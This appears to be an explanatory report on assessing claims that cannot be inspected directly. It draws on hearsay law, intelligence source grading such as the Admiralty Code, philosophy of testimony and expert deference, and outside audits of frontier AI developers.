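# Assessing the credibility of information that assessors cannot inspect directly

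## What it means to judge information one cannot inspect

Judging information one cannot inspect means deciding how far to believe a claim without examining its subject. An intelligence analyst does this with a report from an agent she will never meet, a judge with the terms of a contract that burned in a fire, and an outside reviewer of AI safety with a model that runs only on its maker's computers. They rely instead on reports, ratings, certificates and the conclusions of people who had access. Lawyers, accountants and intelligence services each developed their own vocabulary for the problem, and people working on AI governance have begun to borrow from them.

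In an invented example, a factory sends a regulator a signed letter saying that a sealed tank passed its pressure test. The regulator cannot open the tank, and before the letter arrives it knows only that one such tank in ten is defective. The tank is the underlying object, the thing the claim is about. The factory is the supplier, because it holds the object and provides information about it. The regulator is the assessor, because it must judge the claim. If the regulator's own engineers could examine the tank, that would be an inspection. The factory's letter is an attestation, a statement by someone with access that takes the place of inspection. A trade body that forwarded, graded or summarised the factory's results would be an intermediary. The letter should change the regulator's one-in-ten estimate by an amount that can be calculated and that depends on how often a factory reports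 a pass for a defective tank.

### The chain from object to audience

The regulator learns about the tank through other people. A technician raises the pressure, watches a gauge, and writes down what she sees. A quality manager turns her note into a certificate. The regulator reads the certificate and tells the town council that the tank is safe. The chain runs from the underlying object to a first observer, a report, an intermediary, the assessor, and finally the assessor's audience.

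Intelligence analysts took the idea of such a chain from the courts, where a party offering a physical exhibit has to account for everyone who handled it. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Chains of Custody*, a textbook chapter for analysts, define a chain of custody as the persons or devices that had access to the original evidence, when they had it, and what they did to it. They hold that an analyst very rarely sees the original, and that her own service's collectors, translators and machines may mislead her even when the source did not. In the book's opening chapter, *Intelligence Analysis*, they write E for an event and E* for a source's report of it. In the tank example, E is the tank holding its pressure and E* is the factory's letter. An assessor who has only E* but reasons from E is treating the source's report as certainly true.

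Each link can fail honestly or dishonestly:

| Link | Honest error | Deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Tank to technician | She misreads the gauge, or tests the tank next to it | The factory presents a sound tank in place of the doubtful one |
| Technician to report | She writes the note from memory the next day, and "held" could mean five minutes or an hour | She records a pass for a test she never ran |
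| Report to quality manager | He copies the wrong serial number | He leaves out an earlier test that the tank failed |
| Quality manager to regulator | The regulator takes "tested to standard" to mean the current standard | Someone alters the certificate on its way |
| Regulator to council | The council hears "safe" where the regulator wrote "no sign of a defect" | The regulator conceals its doubts to avoid a dispute |

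The law of hearsay, which governs out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, provides the most careful analysis of the links nearest the object. In *Triangulating Hearsay*, Tribe (1974) divided the listener's inference into two steps. The listener first infers from the words what the speaker believed, and can go wrong if the words are ambiguous or insincere. The listener then infers the outside fact from that belief, and can go wrong if the speaker's memory or perception was faulty, as when a sincere technician is wrong about the tank.

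Evidence from a person's conduct can have the same weaknesses as evidence from their speech. Tribe's example is the 1971 nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska. James Schlesinger, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Anyone who concludes from this that the blast was reasonably safe is relying on what Schlesinger believed, just as if they had taken his word for it. He apparently wanted to calm public fears, so the trip may not have reflected his real opinion. Even if it did, he may have forgotten or misread some of the data behind that opinion.

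An intermediary's weaknesses add to those of the original source. The legal scholar Justin Sevier explains that when a witness in court repeats what somebody else said, the jury faces the failings of both people and loses the means of exposing those of the original speaker. The official notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), which govern US federal courts, list three conditions for ideal testimony: an oath, the witness's presence before the people who decide, and cross-examination. The original speaker met none of them. The committee that wrote the notes did not conclude that courts should reject all such evidence, because it thought a blanket refusal "clear folly" when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none.

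Intermediaries also make clerical mistakes. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2011) contains one in its invented case about a canister of radioactive caesium that goes missing from a warehouse. A security guard's log places a truck with the licence plate MDC-578 at the scene, but a few lines later the analyst concludes that thieves very likely took the canister in truck MDC-678. A reader who saw only the conclusion would look for the wrong truck.

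Doubt also grows with the length of the chain. Suppose that each of the five links in the table has a 0.95 probability of being sound, and that the links fail independently. The probability that all five are sound is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. A broken link does not make the claim false, since most tanks are good whatever their paperwork is like, but it does mean that the certificate may no longer be evidence about this tank. Analysts do not always multiply probabilities in this way. The software that Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues built combines an item's relevance and believability by taking the lower of the two, so "almost certain" and "likely" together give "likely". This rule is convenient for verbal grades, but applied to a chain of custody it would rate five links at 0.95 the same as one, and so overstate the credibility of long chains.

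### Why inspection may be missing

Assessors who cannot inspect information need to know why they can't, because each obstacle has its own remedy and some obstacles are evidence about the supplier's honesty.

Secrecy is the most ambiguous obstacle to inspection, because outsiders can't tell whether a supplier who refuses to open a tank is protecting a trade secret or hiding a crack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details of those models are legitimately confidential. They propose letting a few auditors see sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public still wouldn't see the material, but someone outside the company would have examined it.

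Suppliers may also withhold evidence because disclosing it would be dangerous. This reason resembles secrecy, except that the harm would fall on a third person or the public. *Motion to Disclose Informant's Identity*, a guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office in California, explains that police may decline to name a confidential informant because criminals might kill him. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them could help such a person. In these cases, the supplier may want to be believed and still have good reason not to show its evidence.

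The informant's case also shows that the law can be a separate obstacle to inspection. Police in California have a legal privilege to withhold the informant's name, and a judge can override it only if the informant is a material witness for the defence. According to the District Attorney's Office, prosecutors usually drop the charges at that point and the name stays secret. In other cases, the assessor has no power to compel disclosure. The US rules on proving what a document contained, reprinted in *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), normally require the original, but they relax the requirement when no available judicial process can obtain it.

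Under those rules, whether a court may accept other evidence of a document's contents can depend on who is responsible for the missing original. The court may accept such evidence if the originals no longer exist, unless the party offering it lost or destroyed them in bad faith. It may also accept such evidence against a party who held the original, had notice that its contents would be in dispute, and failed to produce it.

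A less troubling reason for not inspecting information is that checking all of it would take too much work. When records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, a party may offer a summary, provided that it makes the originals or duplicates available to the other side. This condition matters because the people preparing the summary know that an opponent can check it. In AI testing, checking takes staff time and computing power. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes outside assessors who could in principle rerun all of a company's tests but more commonly repeat only those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

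Lack of expertise is the one obstacle that access does not remove. A regulator with no engineer on its staff could inspect the inside of the tank and learn very little. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on public transparency alone, partly because much of the relevant information needs an expert to interpret it. The remedy is to hire or borrow an expert, which moves the problem of trust from the supplier to the expert.

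Several obstacles often apply at once. The regulator may be unable to open the tank because its contents are toxic, its lining is a trade secret, no statute authorizes the inspection, or stopping production would cost too much. If the factory's stated reason changes from one year to the next, that change is also useful information.

### Records, reports and verdicts

An assessor who cannot inspect the object may instead receive a raw record, a report of what somebody observed, or a verdict. For the tank, these could be the trace from the pressure gauge, the technician's statement that the needle did not move, and the word "passed".

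A raw record spares the assessor from trusting anyone's memory or honesty about what happened during the test, but she must still trust that the record is what the supplier claims. *Intelligence Analysis* illustrates this with a video of two men carrying backpacks near the finish of the Boston Marathon in 2013, shortly before two bombs exploded. Anyone can study the images, but their value depends on the FBI's claims that a camera took them on that date, in that street and before the explosions, and none of this is visible in the images. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues list authenticity, accuracy and reliability as the things to check in a camera record. A gauge trace raises the same questions, as well as whether it comes from this tank and whether the factory ran other tests and withheld their traces.

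When the information is a report of an observation, the assessor has to trust the observer. The same paper separates the observer's competence from her credibility. Competence covers access (was she there, and could she see?) and understanding (did she know what she was looking at?). Credibility covers truthfulness, objectivity and the sharpness of her senses. *Intelligence Analysis* warns against confusing the two, which can happen because an honest person who speaks with confidence seems well informed. The technician may be honest but never have learned to read that type of gauge.

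Relying on a verdict takes more trust than relying on either. "Passed" depends on how much pressure the factory applied, for how long, and how much loss it would accept, and an assessor cannot learn any of this from the word. People also chose the standard and decided that the evidence met it. In an AI testing example from the Frontier Model Forum, a developer might conclude from a test of knowledge about pathogens that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The scores could be accurate but the conclusion wrong, because the test may have measured general microbiology. An assessor who receives only the conclusion cannot tell.

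The regulator need not always ask for the records. Without an engineer to interpret it, a gauge trace is just a wavy line, and an honest expert's verdict would be more useful to her. The more practical difficulty is that a single message often mixes all three kinds of information. In the caesium case, the warehouse supervisor tells the analyst that the canister appears in the register, that it is not in its locker, and that someone seems to have forced the lock. The first claim relies on a record that someone else may have kept, the second is an observation, and the third is a verdict about what scratches or bent metal mean. The analyst could reasonably believe him that the locker is empty and still want a locksmith to examine the lock.

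### Intelligence sharing and AI safety review

When one intelligence service passes information to another, the underlying object is usually a person with access to something secret, or an intercepted message. The service that recruited the person is the supplier. Its officers meet him, check what they can of his story, and write a report for the receiving service, whose analysts are the assessors. Ministers and military commanders are the audience. The source may himself be repeating what a friend told him, so the information may be second-hand before any official hears it. The report normally leaves out his name. British police do something similar within their own organisations. Under the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* guidance, an intelligence unit prepares a second version without the source's details and gives it its own reference number, cross-referenced to the original.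 Few readers see both versions. American analysts had the same problem with foreign reporting on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. A US Senate committee, whose conclusions the website OnTheIssues reproduces, recorded that they relied on defectors and foreign governments' services and had no direct access to many of the sources. Services grade sources and reports partly to give assessors some of the knowledge they lack. openDemocracy's *The Butler report*, discussing the British official review of the same intelligence, says that assessments almost always carry caveats, and these also need to reach the minister.

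In AI safety review, the supplier is a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The underlying object is the model, its safeguards and the company's conduct. The developer usually tests the model first, checking for dangerous abilities and then whether the safeguards work. In a risk report, the developer sets out the dangers it sees, the evidence it has gathered and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The assessor may be a government body, a non-profit organisation or a private firm, and its audience includes regulators, insurers, customers and the public.

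Outside reviewers do different jobs, and the names for those jobs are not yet settled. An evaluator measures what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by trying to get round its safeguards. Verification, in Brundage and colleagues' usage, means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An audit is a broader, systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For a frontier AI audit, Brundage and colleagues also require that the auditor be independent of the developer and have deep access to non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, writing from the developers' side, uses the looser term "third-party assessment", which covers checking the company's own work, testing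 the model by other methods, and lending the company specialists it lacks. Those specialists may never be asked whether the company's claims are true, so a developer's statement that outside experts took part does not by itself mean that anyone outside has checked its conclusions.

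## When it is reasonable to believe what one cannot check

A regulator who has only a signed letter about a sealed tank must decide whether the letter gives her enough reason to believe that the tank is sound. Philosophers call such a letter testimony, meaning any statement that one person offers another as true. Hardly any of them doubt that people learn from testimony. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that even David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher claimed as a founder by the side of the debate that demands more of listeners, called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before it is reasonable to believe a speaker.

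### Positive grounds or default trust

Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive grounds, not ultimately based on testimony, for thinking the speaker reliable. On this view, believing a letter rests on perception, memory and inference. The regulator sees the letter, remembers how earlier ones turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the position to Hume and lists Elizabeth Fricker among its modern defenders. Non-reductionists, who include Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and, more recently, C. A. J. Coady, think the listener may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it.

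The main argument for reductionism concerns gullibility. Its premises are that nobody should believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing in the post looks wrong, and that default trust would permit this. If both are true, the listener needs a positive reason to trust the speaker.

One objection to the first premise is that people often seem right to believe strangers. Few would call a traveller in a foreign city unreasonable for believing a passer-by who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. One reductionist reply, which the encyclopedia credits to Kenyon, is that she has grounds for believing him because she can reason from the setting, even if she knows little about him. Against the second premise, non-reductionists such as Goldberg and Henderson require listeners to watch for signs of error, so a reader who would believe anything has no right to believe the blogger. This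 requirement gives only limited protection, because a false post may contain no sign of error that even a watchful reader could catch.

Coady argues that requiring people to have independent grounds for believing testimony is too strict. His first premise is that such grounds are too scarce to support most of what people believe on testimony. To establish that people generally speak the truth, a listener would have to compare their reports with facts about history, medicine and biology that she has never checked. If she checks Alice's word by asking Bill, she is relying on testimony again. His second premise is that most of these beliefs are nevertheless reasonable.

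Fricker answers the scarcity premise by arguing that a listener needs grounds only for trusting this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, not for trusting testimony in general. If a friend says that he has bought a puppy, for example, she can go and look. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that even small children gather evidence of this kind, because they hear adults talk about a cat or a toy that the child can see too. The other premise is harder to deny, but critics say that a right to believe broad enough to cover all those ordinary cases covers too much. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone watches aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. She knows nothing about aliens, so she has no reason to doubt the report, but she has no reason to believe it either.

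Reid defended default trust by comparing testimony with the senses. He argued that people may rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable, and that nature has similarly equipped them for testimony, with tendencies to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. The last tendency is doubtful. Some philosophers cite psychological findings that people are poor at spotting false testimony, although others dispute the findings. They usually use this evidence against reductionists, whose view requires listeners to judge speakers well, but it weakens Reid's argument just as much. The comparison with eyesight is also weak for the cases in this report, because a factory seeking a licence, unlike a person's eyes, may gain by misleading the assessor.

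Lackey takes something from each side. She requires the listener to have some positive grounds, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and she requires the speaker to be reliable in fact. The listener may be unable to tell whether the speaker meets that second requirement. The encyclopedia describes a driver who hears from Rebecca that one road is busy and from Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. It would be odd if the driver could reasonably believe only Rebecca. Philosophers devised the case as an objection to theories that depend entirely on reliability, but it seems to apply to Lackey's requirement too. A regulator with letters from two factories certainly can't use the requirement as a test, since she is trying to find out whether the factories are reliable.

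In professional settings, reductionists and non-reductionists disagree less than their theories suggest. The supplier of the information usually wants a licence, a conviction or a contract, and a non-reductionist can treat that as a reason for doubt. The regulator then needs positive grounds for belief, as the reductionist requires, and the reductionist's ban on grounds that rest on testimony becomes important. A regulator may have received forty letters from a factory, none of which proved false, but that record means little if nobody ever opened a tank. She would have better grounds if she had cut open one tank herself.

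### Believing on someone else's evidence

Both camps mostly discuss claims that the listener could understand and might have checked. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considered a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, could not do it, could not judge it if someone showed it to her, and might not understand it. His example was his own belief in relativity, since he had struggled with first-year calculus. He held that such a person can still have good reason to believe the claim if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it.

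He argues for this from the fact that people in any complex society collectively know far more than one person could learn. If it were irrational to believe anything without possessing the evidence, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their society learned more. A critic could accept that result. But she would then have to call both a patient who follows a cardiologist and one who follows a horoscope irrational, and the word would be of no use to either patient.

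Hardwig also drew a stronger conclusion, that the layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are good, because only the expert can judge that. She can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. She can also ask other experts which expert is best, although this only makes the chain of trust longer.

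An assessor can reasonably believe an expert only if she has good reason to think that the expert did the necessary work. In open science, she can usually find such a reason by asking around a university department or reading criticism of the study. When the data are secret, hardly anyone outside can confirm that the expert did the work at all. Hardwig's argument then applies only if someone the assessor has reason to trust can vouch for both the inquiry and the person who conducted it.

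Hardwig also claimed that the layperson's reason is not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for a proposition grows no stronger when one more person learns that an expert has evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a later reply, rejects this. The reply seems right from the regulator's position. If a sound tank is more likely to pass than a defective one, the letter should make her more confident that the tank is sound, which is all that evidence has to do. Hardwig's point does hold when the regulator repeats the factory's conclusion to the town council, since the case for that conclusion grows no stronger without a second test.

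A different reply is that such a belief may be reasonable but cannot be knowledge, because knowing something requires understanding it and having the evidence. Hardwig answered with a physics article by 99 authors. About 50 physicists had collected the data, and five groups had analysed them, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues reached a given number. If knowing something requires having the evidence oneself, nobody knew the result. Hardwig therefore proposed that either people can know things "vicariously" or only the community knows them. He admitted that a philosopher with enough courage could reject both options and deny that the physicists had knowledge.

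That refusal would matter little to a regulator, because a reasonable belief is enough for deciding whether to license the tank. She should worry more about how much the physicists' example depends on openness among colleagues. The physicists met to argue over the techniques of analysis, and other groups were free to devise better ones. With a secret file, the community that knows what it contains may be only four people who share an office.

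Some philosophers deny knowledge to the listener for another reason. They think nobody can learn a fact from a speaker who does not know it. Lackey's counterexample is a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, so that her pupils seem to learn something she does not believe. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on information from human sources, gives a hypothetical example from intelligence work, in which a mole hands a colleague true and valuable material to pass to the enemy and tells him it is disinformation. An assessor who dismissed the report because the messenger thought it false would lose useful information.

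### Choosing between experts when the data are secret

Hardwig conceded that when equally good experts disagree, a layperson has little basis for deciding whom to believe. She must suspend belief or, if she can't, choose on grounds that are not rational. Goldman called her situation "often daunting" but thought she could sometimes do better, and he listed five kinds of evidence she might use. He had technical subjects in mind. When the data are secret, most of the five are harder to use, for different reasons.

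A layperson deciding which expert to believe can start with their arguments. Goldman accepts that she can seldom check the premises, and he calls those she cannot check "esoteric". She can still watch the exchange. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, this is some sign that the first knows more. Polish and quick answers are poor signs because people can rehearse them. When the data are secret, an unanswered rebuttal can mislead. An insider can win the exchange without showing anything by saying that a confidential test answers the objection, because the outsider has not seen the test and cannot respond. The comparison is fair only on points that both experts had the material to address.

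The layperson may also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns that a guru's followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion, because they would repeat it whether it was right or wrong. Additional experts help only if they reached their view by partly separate routes. Secrecy removes many of those routes, since everyone allowed to see the file reads the same one, which the supplier may have compiled. Five reviewers can correct one another's reading of a gauge trace, but if the factory recorded the trace from a different tank, all five may be wrong.

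Secrecy has less effect on credentials and on the opinions of people who know who is good in a field. A metallurgist's degree is public even when the data on the tank are not, but the regulator cannot learn from it what the metallurgist has seen. Goldman's passing comparison with eyewitnesses is more useful here than his list. A juror who did not witness a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. An expert on secret data is partly an eyewitness, so the regulator should ask when she saw the records, for how long, and who chose them.

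Secrecy about the evidence need not hide an expert's interests, and it is often easy to find out who pays her. But the people with access to the evidence are often the supplier's own staff or contractors, so a layperson may have to choose between an informed expert with a stake in the answer and a disinterested one who has not seen the evidence.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson cannot calculate whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it is running again. Someone who repeatedly picks the right answer from countless possible ones must have some special knowledge, and people she has trained probably share it.

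This test works only when the layperson eventually sees the outcome, and many secret claims never produce one. *From Unreliable Sources* adds that a source may have made too few comparable reports for a success rate to mean anything. An adversary can also supply many true but trivial reports and then insert one important lie. The assessor can protect herself by counting only past claims of similar importance, so that a factory's perfect record on small valves would count for little in judging a tank whose failure would close the factory. But she may then have only two or three cases, or none.

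### Weighing a verdict or deferring to it

A layperson who has chosen an expert can treat the expert's verdict as a strong reason and add it to whatever else she knows, or she can let it replace her own reasoning. Linda Zagzebski argues for replacement, which she calls pre-emption. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) quotes her condition for it: the layperson conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the expert than by working the matter out herself. The layperson does not have to forget her own reasons, but she stops using them.

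The main argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. On 100 questions they will disagree about 34 times, and the expert will be right in 27 of those cases. The layperson will match the expert's 90 per cent if she always defers, but she will do worse if she sometimes backs her own judgement, because she cannot tell which seven cases she has right.

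Critics attack both parts of this. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements made under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. Where that holds, the layperson gains nothing by deferring. Other critics argue that she can sometimes tell when she is right. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without giving reasons. Deferring made sense if the instructor had already considered the trainee's calculations. Otherwise, the trainee might have known something that mattered, and pre-emption would have made him disregard it.

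The two approaches also differ when expert and layperson agree. Critics say the expert's verdict and the layperson's own good reason should together support a belief better than the verdict alone. Defenders of pre-emption reply that the expert has probably used that reason already, so the layperson would be counting it twice. Which side is right depends on the case, and an assessor can often find out by asking the expert what she considered.

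Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. If an otherwise reliable pastor tells a believer that women are inferior, the believer has set aside every reason she might have used to reject the claim. Zagzebski allows a person to stop treating someone as an authority, as when a once sensible doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day. But the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by using some knowledge of her own, so she must keep using at least part of her own reasoning. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), a later reply to critics, Zagzebski says the final test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything in one's mind. She concedes that the most conscientious way to resolve a conflict is sometimes unclear.

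Jäger reports a moderate position that is easier to defend. It holds that pre-emption can be appropriate when the layperson knows nothing relevant and has good reason to think the authority highly reliable. Those who reject pre-emption altogether still have to explain how a layperson should treat an expert's opinion, a question that *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) addresses.

### Two assessors

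The choice matters most when one person has access to the evidence and another has the expertise to assess it. Suppose the factory shows the gauge trace to an inspector with no engineering training but refuses to show it to an experienced engineer, who is told only that the tank held its pressure.

The inspector can hardly interpret the curve herself, so it makes little difference whether she weighs an interpreter's verdict or lets it replace her judgement. If she has good grounds for trusting the interpreter, she should accept the reading. But she should still consider other evidence, such as a date on the trace a week later than the certificate's or a gap of twenty minutes, which an interpreter who looked only at the shape of the curve may not have known about. She can also show the trace to a second engineer who has not spoken to the first. Goldman's comparison of arguments works well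 here because both experts are interpreting the same record.

The factory's technician knows more than the excluded engineer only because the technician was there. Jäger calls this a "purely positional advantage" and compares it to that of someone who phones from another part of the world to say that the sun is shining. If the engineer trusts the technician's honesty and eyesight, she should accept the technician's report of where the needle stood. But that trust gives her no reason to accept the factory's view of what the reading means.

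Pre-emption handles the engineer's case badly. An honest factory that ran the test is more likely to be right about this tank than an engineer who has seen nothing, so it could meet Zagzebski's condition for the whole question. The engineer would then have to set aside what she knows about the alloy and similar tanks, even though she may be the only one able to notice that the result is implausible. *From Unreliable Sources* attributes some intelligence failures to this kind of mistake, including the belief in mobile weapons laboratories, which analysts accepted from trusted sources without asking how probable the claim was beforehand. Weighing can fail in the opposite direction. The same essay gives the example of Israeli intelligence, which ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973.

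The engineer also loses a protection that Hardwig thought experts had. He held that a colleague's bias matters less to a fellow expert, who can test the argument and detect the bias. She can't test this argument against the data, so the factory's honesty matters as much to her as to any layperson. But she can ask how high the pressure went, how long it held, and how warm the tank was. Invented answers may not fit together, and she is far more likely than the inspector to notice if they don't. If the factory lets the inspector read the figures aloud to her, she can reach her own verdict, although she still has to trust that the trace is genuine.

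## Rating the source and rating the information

An engineer may trust a factory technician and still doubt the tank pressure he reports, since someone who is usually right can be wrong about one tank. Intelligence services therefore rate the source and the information separately. Source reliability is how often a source's reports turn out to be true, judged apart from the report being rated. Information credibility is how likely that report is to be true, given everything else known. The US Army used to call information credibility "accuracy", but Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, points out that the word did not refer to whether the source had repeated the information correctly.

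Suppose the regulator has two contacts at the factory. A foreman has given her twenty tips over the years, all of which proved true. He now tells her that the factory tested the tank on the first Sunday in March, but the electricity company's records show that the site had no power that day. A dismissed welder has sent her five complaints, four of them false. He now says that someone repaired a seam on the tank in February, and she already holds an invoice for that repair from a contractor who has never met him. If she graded only the person, she would believe the foreman's implausible report and ignore the welder's confirmed one, and she would probably be wrong both times.

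### The Admiralty Code

The Admiralty Code is the best-known way of recording both judgements. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. A rater gives the source a letter and the information a number. The table paraphrases a January 2003 NATO standard whose text Dragos posted to an online forum.

| Grade | Label | When a rater should give it |
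|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has been right in the past, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and can place some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has proved unworthy of any confidence |
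| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has never used the source before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly comes from a different source than what the service already holds |
| 2 | Probably true | The rater cannot guarantee that the sources are independent, but earlier reports make the information likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is insufficient, but the information fits the target's known behaviour |
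| 4 | Doubtful | The information tends to conflict with that behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The information contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is known that the information could be compared with |

The rater first picks a letter based on the source's record, then picks a number by comparing the report's content with what her service already holds. She makes the two judgments independently. A probable report from a usually reliable source is rated B2, and a report from the same source that can't be checked against anything is rated B6. The foreman's story about the Sunday test would be A5. The welder's story would be D1 or E1, depending on whether a source who is right one time in five deserves any confidence.

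Raters choose between 1 and 2 by asking whether the sources are independent, but they choose between 3, 4 and 5 mostly by asking whether the report fits what the target normally does. A true warning that a peaceful neighbour is about to attack would therefore tend to get a 4 or a 5. A high number may mean only that the report is surprising, and surprising reports are often the ones a government most needs.

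F and 6 mean that no rating could be made, although their position makes them look like the worst grades. They are not middle grades either. A reader who treats F as C assumes that a source with no record has a middling one. Suppose one source has been right in 10 of 20 checked reports and another has never reported before. If each now gives a report that proves true, the first source's record barely changes, to 11 out of 21, while the second source's entire record is that one success.

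Military readers seem to make the opposite mistake. Samet asked officers how likely each accuracy grade was for a report whose source was rated F. Those who thought the two scales were connected gave a 6 the highest average probability, 0.27, and their averages then fell steadily from 0.21 for a 5 to 0.09 for a 1. One would expect this order if they considered an unknown source slightly worse than an unreliable one. Samet also complained that F and 6 make it easy for raters to avoid a hard decision. NATO's standard is meant to prevent this by reserving 6 for cases where no other number is possible.

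### How raters use it

Raters are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but they rarely seem to. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), whose results Samet summarises, studied reports from a US Army field exercise. Many of the reports had no ratings. Of the rated reports, 87 per cent had matching grades (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone accounted for 74 per cent.

Chance can explain some of this matching, but not all of it. When raters give nearly every source a B and nearly every report a 2, most reports will be B2 even if raters choose the two grades independently. But since only 13 per cent of the ratings failed to match, independent grading could have produced B2 in at most about 65 per cent of cases.

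A correlation between the two ratings is not necessarily a mistake, because reliable sources do tend to report true things. As Samet notes, a rater with no other information can do no better than to judge a new report by the source's past record. But a reader who sees a 2 beside a B cannot tell whether the rater compared the report with other evidence or repeated her opinion of the source. The grades also told readers of these reports very little, because three-quarters of the reports were graded B2.

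The credibility of information seems to be much harder to grade than the reliability of its source. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about one time in seven on the reliability of the source and about half the time on the accuracy of the information. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

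### What readers take the grades to mean

In his own experiment, Samet studied readers of the grades. They were 37 army captains near the end of a career course for military intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the code before. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart, with the army manual's explanation of the grades in front of them. Samet excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so his results may overstate how coherent readers' answers are.

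In one task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack for each combination of grades. Their average answers were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
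| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The number had about twice as much influence as the letter. A drop of one number grade lowered the estimate by about 0.15 on average, and a drop of one letter grade lowered it by about 0.07. The captains thought an attack twice as likely after an E1 report as after an A5 report. In another task, they chose one report from each of 100 pairs in which one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

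It is reasonable for the number to have the most influence, because it concerns the report itself. The letter's influence is harder to justify. If the number already reflects how likely the report is to be true given everything known, including who sent it, the letter should make no further difference. Yet with the number held fixed, the captains' estimates fell by an average of 0.28 between A and E. They may have assumed that the rater had ignored the source when choosing the number, as the manual required. But if raters in the field behave as they did in Baker's exercise, readers who assume this are counting the source's reputation twice.

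The captains also disagreed widely about what each grade meant. When they saw a letter or a number alone, their probabilities for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. At least one captain gave 0.70 to a report from a source who was "not usually reliable". On average, the captains expected even a "completely reliable" source to be wrong about one time in seven.

The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades. Samet compared each pair of captains' rankings of the 25 combinations and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A rater can therefore expect a reader to understand that B2 is better than C3, but not how much better.

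### When the letter and the number conflict

A code such as A5 gives the reader reasons for both belief and doubt, so she might judge it differently from one occasion to the next. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and then with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes without any accompanying report. The letter and number agreed in A1 and E5, conflicted sharply in A5 and E1, and conflicted mildly in the other two codes, such as A3 and C1. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how accurate and informative information with each code would be and how likely they were to use it, then answered the same questions again later.

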